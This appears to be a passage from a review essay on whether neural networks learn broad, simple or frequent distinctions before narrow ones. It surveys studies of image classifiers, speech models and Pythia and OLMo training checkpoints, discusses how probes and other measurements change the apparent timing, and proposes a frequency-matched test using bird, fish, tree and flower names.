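The score after one epoch should be interpreted with some caution. Fröhlich and colleagues attribute it partly to the unequal sizes of the two groups. The network also gave a few answers far too often at that point, mainly "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum", so the score depends heavily on how it used those classes. When the researchers changed the order of the training images but kept the starting weights, the overused answers changed. Another run would presumably have overused other classes, even if the broad split had appeared just as early.

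Fröhlich and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 with Adam, and Filus and Żarski used it for all six of their networks. Adam's simplified form would make all modes grow at the same rate in an idealised linear network, as Muon's does. Broad structure still appeared early in the image networks, so real training with Adam doesn't seem to remove the order of learning entirely. Neither study compared Adam with plain gradient descent, which might have produced a stronger order.

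### Speech sounds, words and grammar

Speech has a part hierarchy, in which sounds make up syllables and syllables make up words. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch. The models learned by predicting hidden stretches of audio, without transcripts. The researchers examined a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 100,000 and measured nine kinds of structure, from acoustics through speech sounds, syllables and words to grammatical relations. For speech sounds, for example, they measured how well the models' internal representations of different sounds formed separate clusters. They used a model trained on non-speech recordings as a baseline.

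The nine kinds of structure had clearly different learning curves. The differences partly reflected how much audio each structure spans and how far it is from the raw sound. Two earlier studies, by Khazar Khorrami and colleagues and by Pierre Orhan and colleagues, found that models learn to distinguish speech sounds before words, though the two stages overlap considerably. Orhan's group found that models learn syntax later still. These results fit the simple-first claim and resemble the bottom-up learning of synthetic grammars. Testing the broad-first claim requires a different comparison, such as whether a model separates vowels from consonants before it separates one vowel from another.

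The prediction task also mattered. Two of the six models predicted labels made by clustering raw acoustic features. Another two predicted labels made by clustering the hidden representations of an already trained model, and in these the different kinds of structure developed more nearly in parallel. This resembles Korchinski and colleagues' finding that, in synthetic grammars, a network predicting its own hidden symbols needs no more data for high levels than for low ones. Real speech is much messier than those grammars, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

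### Simple statistics and frequent words in language models

Critics of Rogers and McClelland objected that children don't receive tidy lists of features. In *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* (2018), Huebner and Willits therefore trained recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, on five million words of speech to children up to three years old. The networks' representations of words formed categories within categories. As with Gemma, though, the hierarchy found after training doesn't show the order in which the networks learned its distinctions.

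The most direct support for the simple-first claim comes from language models. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, from step 1 to step 143,000. They compared each model's predictions with the plain frequencies of words and word fragments. The predictions were closest to these frequencies at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter model and at step 128 in the 1-billion-parameter model, then moved away from them. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* had found the same pattern in other models.

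A network can retain a simple statistic after its predictions move away from it. Probes could still recover a word's frequency from the hidden representations long after the predictions had stopped following word frequencies. The four-item network likewise keeps the average it learned first and adds the distinctions to it.

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) provides evidence for the frequent-first claim. The paper examines the word embeddings in 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, an open model from a different developer. It divides the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency and measures how soon the distances between words in each group came to resemble those in the final model. The 100 most common words settled fastest. Their embeddings also lost all resemblance to their random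 starting positions, while most of the less common groups kept some.

The model had more chances to learn the common words. Each appearance of a common word changed its embedding less than each appearance of a rare word did, so the rarer words settled after fewer appearances. Grammatical words such as "the" also settled before words such as "cat", but they are far more common, and Papadimitriou and Prince say they can't separate the effect of word type from that of frequency.

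Toy tasks can separate them. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 tasks of equal difficulty, each asking whether two particular digits in a string of ones and zeros were different. Some tasks came up more often than others, and the network tended to learn these earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time). The researchers estimate the time needed to learn a skill as

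$$T \propto \frac{\kappa}{p},$$

where $p$ is the share of examples that need the skill and $\kappa$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. By this formula, a skill that is three times as hard but four times as common comes first.

They demonstrated such a reversal with pairs of tasks in which the answer to one task (the parent) can be used to compute the answer to the other (the child). When child tasks came up 1.1 times as often as parents, the network learned the parents first. When they came up five times as often, it learned most of the children first, apparently by finding a way to compute their answers directly. So neither the claim that networks learn simple things first nor the claim that they learn frequent things first can hold in general unless the other factor stays fixed.

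### When word categories appear in Pythia

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing when a language model learns categories of things. For each of 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, they trained a probe to recognise the category's members from their unembedding vectors in Pythia-160M. They used two thirds of the words for training and the rest for testing.

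The typical probe's accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 87% by the end of training. All 35 categories passed the researchers' threshold by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. In Pythia-1B, the typical category passed the threshold at step 512.

Word frequency doesn't explain this result. From step 512 onward, probes trained on the vectors did better than probes trained only on frequency, word length and similar properties. The researchers also tested random sets of words with matching properties, and labels shuffled among words with similar properties. By step 1,000, each of the 35 real categories did better than at least 95% of these controls. The early rise also remained when forms such as "dog" and "Dog" were kept on the same side of the split.

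The study therefore controls for frequency, but it has only one level of breadth. If "animal" becomes readable at step 500, the broad-first claim predicts that "bird" will become readable later, and testing this requires measuring "bird". Wang and colleagues' 12 concepts included parts of speech, types of name, and similar broad categories of nouns and verbs, which also had no narrower categories beneath them to compare.

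*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* reports that a model trained on a simplified version of TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, learned broader categories faster than narrower ones. Its main example of a hierarchy is grammatical. The strongest patterns separate verbs from other words, and weaker ones separate verb tenses. It offers the same order as a hypothesis about language models in general. Verbs are also a much larger group than verbs in one tense, so frequency could explain some of the difference in learning speed.

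Crosscoders let researchers study learning without choosing the categories in advance. A crosscoder learns a set of directions, called features, that together reconstruct a model's internal values at many checkpoints. Each feature keeps its identity throughout training. Groups led by Deniz Bayazit and Xuyang Ge applied this method to models' activity on samples of text. A study by He and colleagues applied it to the unembedding weights at 32 checkpoints of each of four models. In Pythia, the features changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, at about the time the word categories appeared. Nearly all features in Pythia-6.9B persisted throughout training, while most in OLMo-2-7B emerged late.

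The choice of checkpoints can greatly change such results. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features appeared early and then faded, but leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced the figure to 0.02%. To relate a feature's timing to its breadth, someone must also work out whether it stands for animals, birds or something unrelated to categories.

### How the measurement changes the date

A language model may represent a distinction before its answers reveal it. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is". In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. He and colleagues explain the gap by writing the score of a word as $h\cdot w$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w$ the word's unembedding vector. Between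 two checkpoints, the score changes by

$$\Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w.$$

The first term is a change in what the model represents, and the second is a change in how it turns that representation into words. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't tell the two changes apart.

To test whether the unembedding's learning speed matters, they trained small models that differed only in its learning rate. Multiplying the rate by four made the typical unembedding feature peak at step 32 instead of step 64, and dividing it by four delayed the peak to step 128. When the unembedding learned slowly, the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers was larger early in training, but the final losses were nearly the same. Using a model's answers to date when it learned a distinction can therefore give a result that depends on a setting that has little to do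 with when the model learned it. For example, if the unembedding vectors for "robin" and "canary" develop late because the words are rare, the model's answers could suggest that it learned broad distinctions first, even if its hidden states had separated all the levels at the same time.

Probes have the opposite weakness, because they can succeed even when the model has learned little. Wang and colleagues trained one to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, on sentences with misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. Guessing from only the last word before the verb was 85% accurate, while the probe on the model's hidden states was 93% accurate. In their main tests, they corrected for this kind of shortcut by giving each word a random label, training a second probe on those labels, and subtracting its score. The remaining score is the part that the probe can't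 get by memorising words.

They also measured when the training loss is sensitive to a concept. Suppose that a probe uses $k$ of the $d$ directions in a layer, and that these contain a share $\pi$ of the loss's squared gradient with respect to the layer's activity. Random directions would contain a share of $k/d$ on average, so the researchers calculate

$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

and subtract the same quantity for the random-label probe. They call the result Concept Energy. A value of 1 means that the gradient is twice as concentrated on the concept as on its control, compared in each case with random directions.

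In the smaller Pythia model, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 concepts, and in the larger model for 9. Using the highest peak instead of the first lowered the counts to 8 and 7, and using the time by which half of the total energy had accumulated lowered both to 4. These counts concern the order of two events for the same concept, but the choice of event could also reverse the apparent order of two concepts, such as "animal" and "bird".

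Averaging can hide the steps altogether, so a smooth loss curve is compatible with learning individual distinctions in stages. Minniti and colleagues found that the loss on each of the 64 toy tasks fell suddenly, but the falls came at different times, so the average loss declined smoothly. The average took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task. They cite a similar result for language models by Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the overall average had hidden.

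An average date can also fall at a time when little happened. For word frequency in Pythia-1B, the probe's score rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others. The combined date in Wang and colleagues' analysis falls between these two periods, when at most one layer had its fastest rise.

### A test for broad-first learning in language models

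The claim that networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones has good support in image classifiers. It remains untested in large language models, because none of these studies tracks both a broad and a narrow distinction among the same words during training while controlling for word frequency.

A suitable test could use names of birds, fish, trees and flowers, with word frequency matched across the four groups. At each checkpoint, one probe would separate animals from plants, and another would separate birds from fish using animal words only. Information that a salmon is an animal would then not help the second probe, and guessing would give 50% on both tests. Each probe should train on the same number of words, because a probe with more examples can detect a weaker pattern. Random groups of the same size and word frequency would provide a baseline, as random groups did for ImageNet.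 The researchers would also need to test the model's answers separately from its hidden states, and to report each distinction separately in several training runs.

Pythia's public checkpoints are probably too far apart for this. Most of the broad categories developed between steps 128 and 1,000, and the only checkpoints between those are at steps 256 and 512. In the calculation for word2vec-like models, the network took about 1.4 times as long to half-learn bird versus fish as to half-learn animal versus plant. With a similar ratio, Pythia could half-learn both distinctions between two neighbouring checkpoints. The test would need a new training run with checkpoints every few steps between steps 128 and 1,000.

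The words should also include cases where the broader distinction is the weaker one. A broad but varied category, such as tools, may be weaker than a narrow but coherent one, such as birds. Researchers can calculate the strength of each distinction from how often words occur together in the training text, before they look at any checkpoint. If the model learned the narrow category first in such cases, the result would support the theory behind the toy datasets and count against a general rule that broad categories are learned first.
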